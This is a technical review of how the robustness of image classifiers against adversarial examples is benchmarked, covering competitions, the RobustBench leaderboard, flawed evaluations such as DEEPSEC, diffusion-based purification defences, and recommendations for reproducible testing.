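| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Almost four years of further attacks lowered accuracy by only 1.62 percentage points from the result for PGD with restarts. This is good evidence that the network is robust within its perturbation budget, and few other defences have been tested for as long. The organisers stopped accepting entries in May 2022.

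A parallel contest used the CIFAR-10 photographs, *cifar10 challenge* (2017), and its organisers released the secret weights that December. Each contest compared attacks on a single network, so neither could rank defences. Croce and colleagues add that some attacks may have become overfitted to such heavily used networks. On the CIFAR-10 challenge, the best attack led the second by 0.03 percentage points (three images), and the second led the third by 0.04 (four images). Each additional image fooled lowers the upper bound on that network's robust accuracy, but a lead of three images is very weak evidence that one attack is better in general.

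### A competition with secret images

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest at the NIPS 2017 conference that invited both attacks and defences. The organisers collected new photographs that fitted ImageNet's classes, gave entrants 1,000 of them for development, and kept 5,000 secret for the final round. None of the photographs had appeared in a public dataset, so no team could have trained its defence on the test images.

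The organisers labelled the photographs with an existing ImageNet classifier and then checked the labels by hand. If they discarded the photographs that failed this check, the sets over-represent images that an ordinary classifier gets right, so scores on them will tend to be higher than on a random sample.

For targeted attacks, the organisers supplied a target label with each image. They also split the images into batches of 100 and drew a budget for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. A final score therefore combines results from four budgets and can't be read as a score at any one of them. The attack programs had no access to the defences and had 500 seconds per batch, an average of five seconds per image.

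The final round had 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. The organisers ran every attack against every defence and ranked the defences by average accuracy. Judging by the published point totals, 145 attacks counted towards that average. Afterwards, the organisers calculated each defence's accuracy against the attack that reduced it most.

| Final rank | Average over all attacks | Against the most damaging attack |
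|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| 3 | 91.5 | 26.7 |
| 4 | 91.2 | 29.2 |
| 5 | 91.1 | 6.8 |
| 24 | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| 56 (best baseline) | 77.3 | 1.9 |

The winner, a network trained to remove adversarial changes before classification, labelled 95.3% of images correctly on average but only 11.8% (592 of 5,000) under one of the attacks, the one an attacker would choose. The defence with the best worst-case score finished 24th.

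Even the last column overstates robustness, because it gives the result of one attack at a time, whereas robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if any attack succeeds on it. If two attacks each succeeded on a different half of the images, the worst-case score would be 50% and robust accuracy would be zero. The attacks were also all black-box. A white-box attack later reduced the accuracy of the second-placed defence, random resizing and padding by Cihang Xie's team, to 0%.

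After the competition, researchers kept using the 1,000 development images, mainly to test transfer attacks, because the set is small and includes both correct and target labels. Papers that use the set are tested on the same images, but the margin of error is still about ±3 points at a score of 50%. The images have also been public since 2017, so using them no longer guards against training on the test set.

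A second competition followed in 2018. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues describe its aim as developing attacks that need few queries and use only the model's final decision. Both competitions had a deadline, and Croce and colleagues point out that they could therefore show only which defences were best at the time.

### DEEPSEC and the cost of a faulty benchmark

Unlike a competition, the RobustML website stayed open. It collected the robustness claims of published defences and other people's attacks on them. But its maintainers did not run a standard attack of their own, so a defence that nobody else had attacked kept its original score. Outside evaluations arrived too rarely to keep the site up to date.

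DEEPSEC (Ling et al., 2019) avoided that problem by running many attacks against many defences on one platform. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) showed that the results were badly wrong. Ling and colleagues had made their adversarial examples on an undefended network and replayed them on each defence. This measures how well attacks transfer between networks, although they described the test as white-box.

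They then averaged the results over attacks and even over threat models. A reported robustness of 60% meant that an attacker who picked a norm at random, and then an attack at random, would fail 60% of the time, but Carlini notes that no attacker would do this.

Several of DEEPSEC's attacks had coding faults. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, its FGSM attack succeeded 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same network. Its PGD attack succeeded on 82.4% of the digits, compared with 100% in earlier work. DEEPSEC's version of PGD adversarial training used a small network, mixed in clean images and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. Based on this version, Ling and colleagues concluded that an older, weaker form of adversarial training works better than the PGD form, which contradicted earlier results.

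One of Carlini's examples shows how a changing denominator can reverse a comparison. DEEPSEC kept only the adversarial examples that had fooled the undefended network. A one-step attack aimed at the least likely label produced 134 such examples from 1,000 images, and 39% of them, or about 52, also fooled an adversarially trained network. With the iterative version of the attack, all 1,000 examples fooled the undefended network and 163 of them, or 16.3%, fooled the defended one. The one-step attack is weaker and fooled the defended network on only about a third as many images, yet it looked more than twice as effective.

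Two simple checks would have revealed problems with DEEPSEC. In one of its MNIST tables, an attacker with a budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than one with a budget of 0.2, which is impossible for an attack that works properly. When Carlini ran the platform's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, of which drawing 1,000 random images accounts for only about 1.5.

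A coding error in a shared platform affects every defence tested on it, rather than a single paper, and gives all the results a false consistency. Carlini recommends comparing any new version of an attack with an existing one, which Ling and colleagues could have done with the open-source library CleverHans. According to Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC* page, the platform's code did not change between May 2019, when the critique appeared, and the index's last check in August 2024.

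### Curves instead of single scores

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Dong, Fu and colleagues set out to avoid DEEPSEC's faults. They directly attacked 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, using the original code and weights. Their 15 attacks ranged from white-box methods to ones that use only the model's final label. Where a defence obscured its gradients, they adapted the white-box attacks. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 random ImageNet validation images, each with a random target label for the targeted attacks.

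They also replaced the single score with a curve of accuracy against the perturbation budget ε. For each image, they searched for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds. The accuracy at any ε is the share of images whose smallest budget exceeds it, so one set of searches produces the whole curve. A second curve shows how accuracy falls as the attack takes more steps or queries.

The accuracy curves of two defences sometimes cross as the perturbation budget grows. Against white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, the TRADES network was more accurate than an ordinary adversarially trained one at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15, so a test at only one of those budgets could have favoured either network. Both budgets are well above the usual 8/255 (about 0.03), where TRADES was more accurate.

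However, the attacks were not strong enough. On three of the eight CIFAR-10 models, a black-box attack reduced accuracy more than any white-box attack did, which is a well-known warning sign. The table compares each model's lowest accuracy under the four white-box attacks with its accuracy under NATTACK, a black-box attack that uses the model's output probabilities. Accuracies are in per cent at ε = 8/255.

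| CIFAR-10 defence | Best white-box attack | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, an ensemble of three networks | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| JPEG compression | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 56.8 | 55.8 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 48.3 | 48.6 |
| RSE, which adds random noise | 23.5 | 48.6 |

The ensemble looked about five times as robust under the white-box attacks as it did under NATTACK. RSE looked more robust under NATTACK, because its random answers confuse an attacker who relies on queries, so neither kind of attack is enough by itself to measure robustness. RobustBench later listed TRADES at 53.08% and the network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04%. These scores are 2.7 and 4.3 points below the lowest that Dong and colleagues found for the same designs using white-box or query-based attacks.

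The platform used for these tests became ARES, which Liu and colleagues later used for their ImageNet benchmark. Croce and colleagues object that Dong and colleagues left out some of the best defences and attacks of the time, and that in a few cases they reported higher robustness than the original papers had.

### How a defence gets onto RobustBench

RobustBench combines the open-ended format of RobustML with a fixed attack that its maintainers run themselves. A defence goes through these steps:

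1. Its designers publish a paper and send the maintainers the trained weights, which can stay private. The network must satisfy three restrictions, which rule out randomised defences, among others.
2. The maintainers use the same budget for every model on a leaderboard. CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar pictures in 100 classes, has the same L-infinity budget as CIFAR-10, which also has an L2 leaderboard.
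3. They test on all 10,000 CIFAR images, or on 5,000 ImageNet validation images whose file names are public.
4. They run AutoAttack independently of the designers.
5. If the black-box Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, the software prints a warning. The leaderboard then marks the AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable. On CIFAR-10, 0.2 points is 20 images.
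6. Anyone can submit the result of a stronger attack. The lowest accuracy found so far goes into a separate column, "best known robust accuracy", which determines the ranking.

The maintainers can temporarily list a model without having its weights if its designers ran AutoAttack themselves, but they mark the score as unverified and may remove it later.

The introductory example in the software that Croce and colleagues maintain also shows the risk of small samples. It attacks a CIFAR-10 network on the first 50 test images, using only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, and the network keeps 52% accuracy. Under the full AutoAttack on all 10,000 images, the network keeps 59.53%. A stronger attack cannot raise accuracy on the same images, so the 50 images must be harder than average for this network. With only 50 images, the margin of error is about ±14 percentage points.

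Shared code can still contain errors. The project also ranks models on photographs with non-adversarial damage such as fog and blur. Until May 2022, its ImageNet test resized and cropped photographs that were already the right size. Correcting this swapped the top two models. Because everyone's scores came from the same code, one correction fixed the whole ranking, which would have been impossible if the scores had come from separate papers.

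### What standard testing exposed

In early April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the L-infinity norm listed 98 defended models and one ordinary network. The best model kept 73.71% accuracy under attack, and the weakest defences had hardly any robustness.

| Entry | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leading entry, WideResNet-94-16 (ICML 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
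| Mądry and colleagues (ICLR 2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| k-winners-take-all (ICLR 2020) | 79.28% | 7.40% |
| Manifold regularization (preprint, 2020) | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| Restricted hidden space (ICCV 2019) | 89.16% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian regularization (ICLR 2020) | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| ClusTR (preprint, 2020) | 91.03% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.00% |

Two of the three defences that scored below 1% had passed peer review at major conferences. A score of 0.26% means that the model still classified 26 of the 10,000 images correctly under attack. AutoAttack with its standard settings was enough to expose these defences, without an adaptive attack.

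The k-winners-take-all defence, by Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the others to zero, which makes gradients unreliable. Its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Square Attack had done much better than the gradient-based attacks, so Croce and colleagues ran it from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. They added the warning in step 5 because of this case.

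All the entries below 40% date from 2019 or 2020. Researchers may now run AutoAttack before they publish and abandon defences that fail it, which would be a success for the benchmark. But they also have little reason to submit a weak defence, so the leaderboard cannot show how common weak defences still are.

Even between sound entries, a difference in score may not come from the training method alone. The leading model is almost 30 points ahead of the network of Mądry and colleagues, but its designers also used a larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. The leaderboard's column for extra training data lists none for this model, because synthetic images do not count. Only a note under the title mentions them. To judge whether a training method is better, readers still have to find entries with the same network and similar data.

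### Defences that look good only under AutoAttack

A fixed public attack can distort results even when designers do not cheat. If they try many versions of a defence and keep the one with the highest AutoAttack score, they will tend to select versions that AutoAttack handles badly.

MeanSparse, whose ImageNet score also shrank under a stronger attack, benefited from this kind of weakness on CIFAR-10. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a further attack lowered that to 73.10%, and it now ranks second. Its score also fell when it was applied to another CIFAR-10 network and, in the CIFAR-100 list that RobustBench published that month, to a third. A fourth entry, which adds a block that solves a differential equation (a neural ODE) to an existing network, fell even further. The table compares each modified network's score, in per cent, with that of the robust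 network it was built on.

| Modification | Dataset | Original network | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural ODE block, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

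Under AutoAttack, the modifications seemed to improve robustness by 1.0 to 4.7 points. Under the best known attack, all four modified networks were less robust than the originals, by 0.4 to 2.4 points, though the smaller losses could be due to chance.

The stronger attacks were simple. Against MeanSparse, the evaluators ran AutoAttack's version of PGD with an approximate gradient for the added step, as one would for a non-differentiable filter. Against the neural ODE, they made adversarial examples on the original network and tried them on the modified one. Anyone who adds a component to a published network can do the same with only one extra attack run.

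RobustBench's warning worked for the neural ODE but failed for MeanSparse, whose entries have no warning. Square Attack can reveal that gradients are failing only if it finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks missed. If all four attacks miss the same ones, the software prints no warning. About a third of the CIFAR-10 entries, mostly older ones, have "Unknown" in the warning column.

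AutoAttack scores have been much more reliable for ordinary adversarially trained networks. The designers of 11 CIFAR-10 entries also tested their networks with an attack that tries many target labels, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack called MALT lowered two scores by 0.01 and 0.06 points. An AutoAttack score is therefore probably close to the lowest accuracy that current attacks can achieve on such a network. The score is much less reliable when a defence changes how the network computes its answer.

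Croce and colleagues accept that AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, and they treat adaptive attacks as a complement to it. They say they will replace AutoAttack if a new standard attack consistently does better with similar compute. The column for the best known attack is a good remedy once somebody finds a stronger attack. Until then, a defence keeps its AutoAttack score, so RobustBench depends on volunteers much as RobustML did, though it has a far better starting point.

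### An ageing leaderboard

The project's description of 22 May 2026 still had the same leading CIFAR-10 model, and none of the L-infinity lists for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had an entry from after 2024. The most recent item under "News" was from May 2022. The resources needed to compete with a model trained on 300 million synthetic images may have discouraged new entries, or researchers may have moved on to other kinds of defence, but the lists alone don't show which.

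The lack of new entries matters because many recent papers report AutoAttack scores that only their own authors have checked. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* has a half-point difference that came from a lighter version of the attack, and an independent run removes discrepancies of this kind. The top of the leaderboard may no longer be the state of the art, and a new defence with a higher score may not have passed the same test.

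Years of testing on the same images could also have favoured defences that happen to suit them. Croce and colleagues checked for this in 2021 by running AutoAttack on related datasets, including CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected to resemble CIFAR-10's. Among the models they tested, which predate the current leaders, those that were more robust on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more robust on the other datasets, so the ranking did not depend only on how well each model happened to suit the original 10,000 test images.

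A more basic objection is that the threat models are narrow. A model only has to withstand small changes under one norm at one budget, and the curves of Dong and colleagues show that models can rank differently at another budget. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. They defend these threat models as the most studied and say that robustness under them has helped in other areas, such as reusing networks for new tasks and understanding what networks have learned.

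One of their own examples shows that the scores can carry over poorly to other kinds of image change. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the strongest level of artificial fog, an ordinary network was 74.4% accurate, while three adversarially trained ones were 22.0% to 38.8% accurate. Fog was a bad case for them, but averaged over many kinds of image damage, one of the best L-infinity networks was 82.82% accurate, compared with 73.46% for the ordinary network. In 2021, Croce and colleagues listed sparse changes, adversarial patches and combinations of norms as possible additions, but in May 2026 the software still accepted only L-infinity, L2 and common image damage.

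MNIST has no leaderboard on RobustBench, and the old MNIST challenge ranked attacks on one network. Someone who tests a defence only on MNIST therefore has no maintained leaderboard to submit it to.

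## Testing defences that the leaderboards exclude

RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence on every dataset: those with zero gradients, those that behave randomly, and those that run an optimisation loop each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues exclude them because no standard attack tests them reliably. They add that such defences, unless they come with a proof of robustness, often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The designers of these defences therefore have to build their own tests, which often use only a few hundred images because the attacks take so much computation.

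### Why a fixed attack misjudges them

A defence that rounds each pixel to one of a few values has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value. PGD then has no direction to move in. Black-box attacks still work, but they are usually weaker than gradient-based attacks on a model with useful gradients. An adaptive attacker can compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of the rounding, a technique called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). But the right approximation depends on the defence, so a fixed attack cannot include it.

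A defence that uses randomness can classify the same image differently each time it runs. If an attack computes its gradient from one random draw, the resulting change to the image may not cause an error on the next draw. The usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over many draws. AutoAttack has a version for random defences that does this, but it isn't always stronger than the standard version. Randomness also makes robust accuracy ambiguous, because the model may misclassify an altered image on one attempt and classify it correctly on the next.

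A defence with an optimisation loop adjusts the image over many steps before classifying it. The attacker needs the gradient, which measures how a change to the original image affects the result of the last step. Computing it takes a lot of memory or time, and a shortcut can produce a wrong gradient without any error message.

### DiffPure and its 512 images

Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step. A diffusion purifier uses one as a defence. It adds random noise to the incoming image to drown out the attacker's changes, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The best-known example is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, presented as the first purifier of this kind. Its noising step is

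noisy image = √α × image + √(1 − α) × noise,

where a smaller α hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. At the CIFAR-10 setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness steps, five times the attacker's budget of 8. DiffPure then removes it in 100 small steps.

On a V100 graphics card, purifying and classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 10.6 seconds, compared with 0.055 seconds for classification alone. An attack with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step has to run the purifier 4,000 times for each image. Processing images in batches is faster, but attacking all 10,000 test images would still take a lot of computation. Nie and colleagues therefore measured clean accuracy on the full test set and robust accuracy on a fixed random subset of 512 images.

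"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification", which introduced DiffPure, ran both versions of AutoAttack and reported the lower accuracy. It computed gradients through DiffPure's 100 steps with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards instead of storing the intermediate images. It also checked this method on a simple problem with a known answer, tried a smaller step size, varied the number of random draws and ran the black-box Square Attack separately. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy at ε = 8/255, compared with 65.24% on the same 512 images for the best adversarially trained network of the same size without extra training data.

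Nie and colleagues also checked the subset by testing published defences on it and comparing the results with RobustBench's scores. In the table, a positive difference means the defence scored higher on the 512 images.

| Test | Defences | Average difference, in points | Largest difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 11 | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 10 | 0.0 | +1.7 |
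| ImageNet, L-infinity | 4 | +1.6 | +2.9 |

They concluded that most gaps were below 1.5 points and that the relative performance of the defences stayed the same. The first claim is right, since 16 of the 25 gaps were that small. The second is nearly right, although three pairs of defences with similar scores changed order. The CIFAR-10 subset was slightly easier than the full test set under the L-infinity norm, but DiffPure and its rivals were tested on the same images. DiffPure's lead of about 28 images would be statistically significant unless the two defences had different results on more than about 200 of the 512 images. The small sample was therefore not the main weakness of the test.

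### What stronger attacks found

The adjoint method gives exact gradients in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead computed gradients through a surrogate process, a shorter version of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and so fits in memory. They then tested the altered images on the full purifier. They also used 512 random images, with 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per gradient.

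*ADBM* later used gradient checkpointing to avoid the approximation. Checkpointing saves memory by recomputing intermediate results as needed. The table shows how much DiffPure's CIFAR-10 score depends on the gradient and the attack.

| Source | Gradient | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint method | PGD with EOT | 74.38% |
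| Lee and Kim | Surrogate process | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate process | PGD with EOT | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* (2024) | Full gradient | PGD with EOT | 45.83% |

Changing only the gradient lowered accuracy by 27.5 points. With surrogate gradients, replacing AutoAttack with PGD lowered it by 16.8 points. The last two rows differ by only one point, so the surrogate process seems to have been a good approximation.

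Chance can explain only a little of the fall from 70.64% to 46.84%. At these scores, two separate random samples of 512 images would usually differ by less than 6 points, but this drop was 24 points. If Nie and colleagues had run their attack on all 10,000 images, the margin of error would have shrunk from ±3.9 to ±0.9 points, but the score would still have been more than 20 points too high.

On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues measured 40.93% for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 and 37.89% for Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50. Lee and Kim measured 38.71% and 39.11%, which reverses the order. Gaps of 3.0 and 0.4 points on about 500 images can hardly show which defence is better. A larger sample would help, and a stronger attack might too, because Lee and Kim used only 20 PGD steps.

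When an attack that uses no gradients beats one that does, the gradient attack is probably weak. This did not happen with DiffPure, which kept 85.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack, well above its AutoAttack score. Nie and colleagues took this as evidence that misleading gradients were not a problem. But randomness in a defence's outputs also hampers attacks that rely on queries, so a poor result for Square Attack is weak evidence that a random defence's gradients are sound.

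Weak attacks also led to wrong conclusions about how to build a purifier. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, steers the denoising to keep the result close to the input image. Under a BPDA attack, accuracy was 75.23% without steering and 75.59% with it, so the steering seemed harmless. When Lee and Kim attacked with surrogate gradients, accuracy was 38.44% without steering and 24.06% with it. Nie and colleagues had also reported that DiffPure made an adversarially trained classifier more robust, but in Lee and Kim's test, one such classifier kept 69.03% accuracy by itself and 58.24% with purification.

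### Repeated attempts

These scores come from testing each altered image against a single random purification. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, object that a real attacker may submit the same image again. An altered image that fools the system in 30% of random purifications has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues found that the robustness of diffusion purification collapses when the attack uses accurate gradients and repeated attempts.

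An evaluator who counts an attack as successful if the defence fails at least once in ten attempts should apply the same rule to unaltered images. A defence that mislabels an unaltered image in 5% of purifications will mislabel it at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time. Only failures above that rate can be attributed to the attack.

DiffBreak also introduced an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes while keeping the picture similar to the original. In a later test, this attack cut the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%. The attack does not stay within an L-infinity budget, so that result can't be compared with the 46% in the table.

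### Purifiers that optimise the image

CLIPure cleans an image by optimisation, guided by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its designers reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% for two versions on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) corrected the gradient and measured 0.0% for both.

The error concerns what happens inside the loop. One step of such a purifier changes the image z to

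z′ = z − η∇L(z),

where L is the loss that the purifier tries to reduce and η is the step size. If the attacker changes z slightly, z′ changes by that amount times

I − η∇²L(z).

The second term arises because ∇L(z) itself depends on z. PyTorch, a software library many researchers use, treats ∇L(z) as a constant unless the programmer sets the create_graph option. Without that option, the attack omits the second term at every step and follows the wrong gradient. More random draws do not correct this, because the term is missing from every draw.

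Wesego and Rooshenas proposed TARO, a purifier that combines the results of denoising at several noise levels. On CIFAR-10, a two-level version kept 88.27% accuracy under PGD with 20 steps, 20 draws and an approximate gradient, but only 71.09% under AutoAttack with gradients computed through the whole optimisation. To save computation, they ran AutoAttack on only 128 images, which gives a margin of error of about ±8 points, too small to explain the 17-point drop.

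The same 128 images are too few to rank the better defences. A version of TARO that also uses a learned model of adversarial changes scored 87.50%, and AAOpt, an earlier purifier by the same researchers, scored 85.54%. The difference is two or three images, though Wesego and Rooshenas describe the new version as the most robust. Neither test used PGD with full gradients, which was much stronger than AutoAttack against DiffPure.

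### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Defences continued to fail after adaptive evaluations became common. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with one, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which their designers had tested adaptively. They broke all thirteen and reduced most of them to the accuracy of a model without the defence. The designers of twelve defences accepted that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

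The attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those the defences' designers had used. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had left part of the defence out of the gradient calculation, or had used a loss that could reach its maximum while the predicted label was still correct. With such a loss, even a perfect search would fail, whether the evaluation used 100 images or 10,000.

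An evaluation on a full test set can still overstate a defence's robustness. The AutoAttack score for k-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen defences, came from all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but running Square Attack from more random starts lowered it by 11 points.

Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so their result doesn't mean that every published defence would fail. They add that the underlying techniques may still have some merit. Because no single attack strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated. A leaderboard therefore couldn't solve the problem just by adding more attacks to its standard set.

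### Checking the attack without a leaderboard

An evaluator can start by raising the budget until accuracy reaches zero. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture the same grey, so a deterministic classifier can get at most 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set right. If accuracy under attack stays well above that, the attack is faulty. This check catches serious errors, but an attack that passes it may still be weak at 8/255.

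For a random defence, the evaluator should increase the number of draws per gradient until the score stops falling, but that alone is not enough. Nie and colleagues saw DiffPure's L-infinity score level off at about five draws, yet later attacks reduced its accuracy far below that level. Averaging can even weaken an attack, as Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer*. Suppose making a pixel brighter defeats half of the random purifications and making it darker defeats the other half. The two gradients cancel out when averaged, although an attacker who concentrated on one half would succeed in about half of all attempts. Wang and colleagues therefore aim their attack at the purifications that are easiest to defeat.

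Testing the final altered images also takes many random draws, and *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recommends at least 50. An image that survives all 50 could still have as much as about a 6% chance of failing on another draw.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann et al., 2022) proposes a direct test of an attack's strength. The evaluator keeps most of the defended network but trains a new two-class output layer for each test image, so that an adversarial example is certain to exist within the budget. The layer learns to put points close to the image in one class and at least one other point within the budget in the other. The evaluator then runs the attack from the defence's original evaluation on the modified network. If the attack finds no adversarial example, it is too weak, because one exists. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the original attack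 failed this test, while stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed.

This test works on small samples because the evaluator knows the right answer for every image. An attack that misses the planted example on 20 of 50 images is clearly too weak. Passing the test is weaker evidence that an attack is strong enough, since the planted examples may be easier to find than those in the original network.

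Evaluators can use *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) to choose an attack. It compares 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks and gives each the same maximum number of queries, counting every forward and backward pass through the model. It also keeps the best adversarial example an attack finds, whereas many implementations return only the last one.

Cinà and colleagues measure each attack against the best result that any attack in the set achieved on each image. They plot accuracy against the perturbation budget and calculate the area under the curve, which is smaller for stronger attacks. The score is

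optimality = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A_best),

where A is the area for the attack, A_best is the area for the combined best results, and A₀ is the area if accuracy never fell. With A₀ = 0.09, A = 0.045 and A_best = 0.03, the optimality is 0.75. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 1. Cinà and colleagues found that different implementations of the same attack could give very different results, and they identified five programming errors. An evaluator should therefore name the software and version as well as the attack.

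The 2026 successor by Scionis and colleagues combines several attacks and divides a fixed number of queries among them. Some attacks need only 100 or 200 queries, which leaves more for the others. Under the L1 norm, which RobustBench does not cover, the combined attack matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of 13 defences with 4,000 queries per image and on all 13 with 12,000.

For a diffusion purifier, 4,000 queries with 20 draws each would require 80,000 passes through the whole system per image. These rankings also measure how close an attack comes to the best in its own set, so a high score does not guarantee success against an unusual defence. An evaluator can start with a high-ranking attack but still has to adapt its loss and gradient to the defence.

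### What to publish

Without a leaderboard, nobody else runs the test unless a paper contains enough to repeat it. At a minimum, its authors should publish:

- **Image IDs.** List the file name or index of every test image, along with the resizing and cropping steps. Testing a few well-known defences on the same images, as Nie and colleagues did, also shows whether the sample is unusually easy.
- **Target labels.** Give the label for each image if the attack is targeted, or the complete list if it tries several.
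- **Random seeds.** Record separate seeds for choosing the images, starting the attack and running the defence.
- **The outcome for every image.** Give the model's answer before the attack and after it, for every random draw. Readers can use these answers to calculate the success rate over repeated attempts. The altered images are worth including too. At 8 bits per value, 512 of them take up about 1.6 MB for CIFAR-10 and 77 MB for ImageNet.
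- **Code.** Release the attack as well as the defence, with all settings and software versions. A mistake like the one in the CLIPure test may come down to one missing option, which a written description of the attack would probably not mention.
- **Weights.** Provide the exact classifier and purifier behind the published scores. Otherwise a re-evaluation may test a different model from the one in the paper, as happened with adversarial logit pairing.
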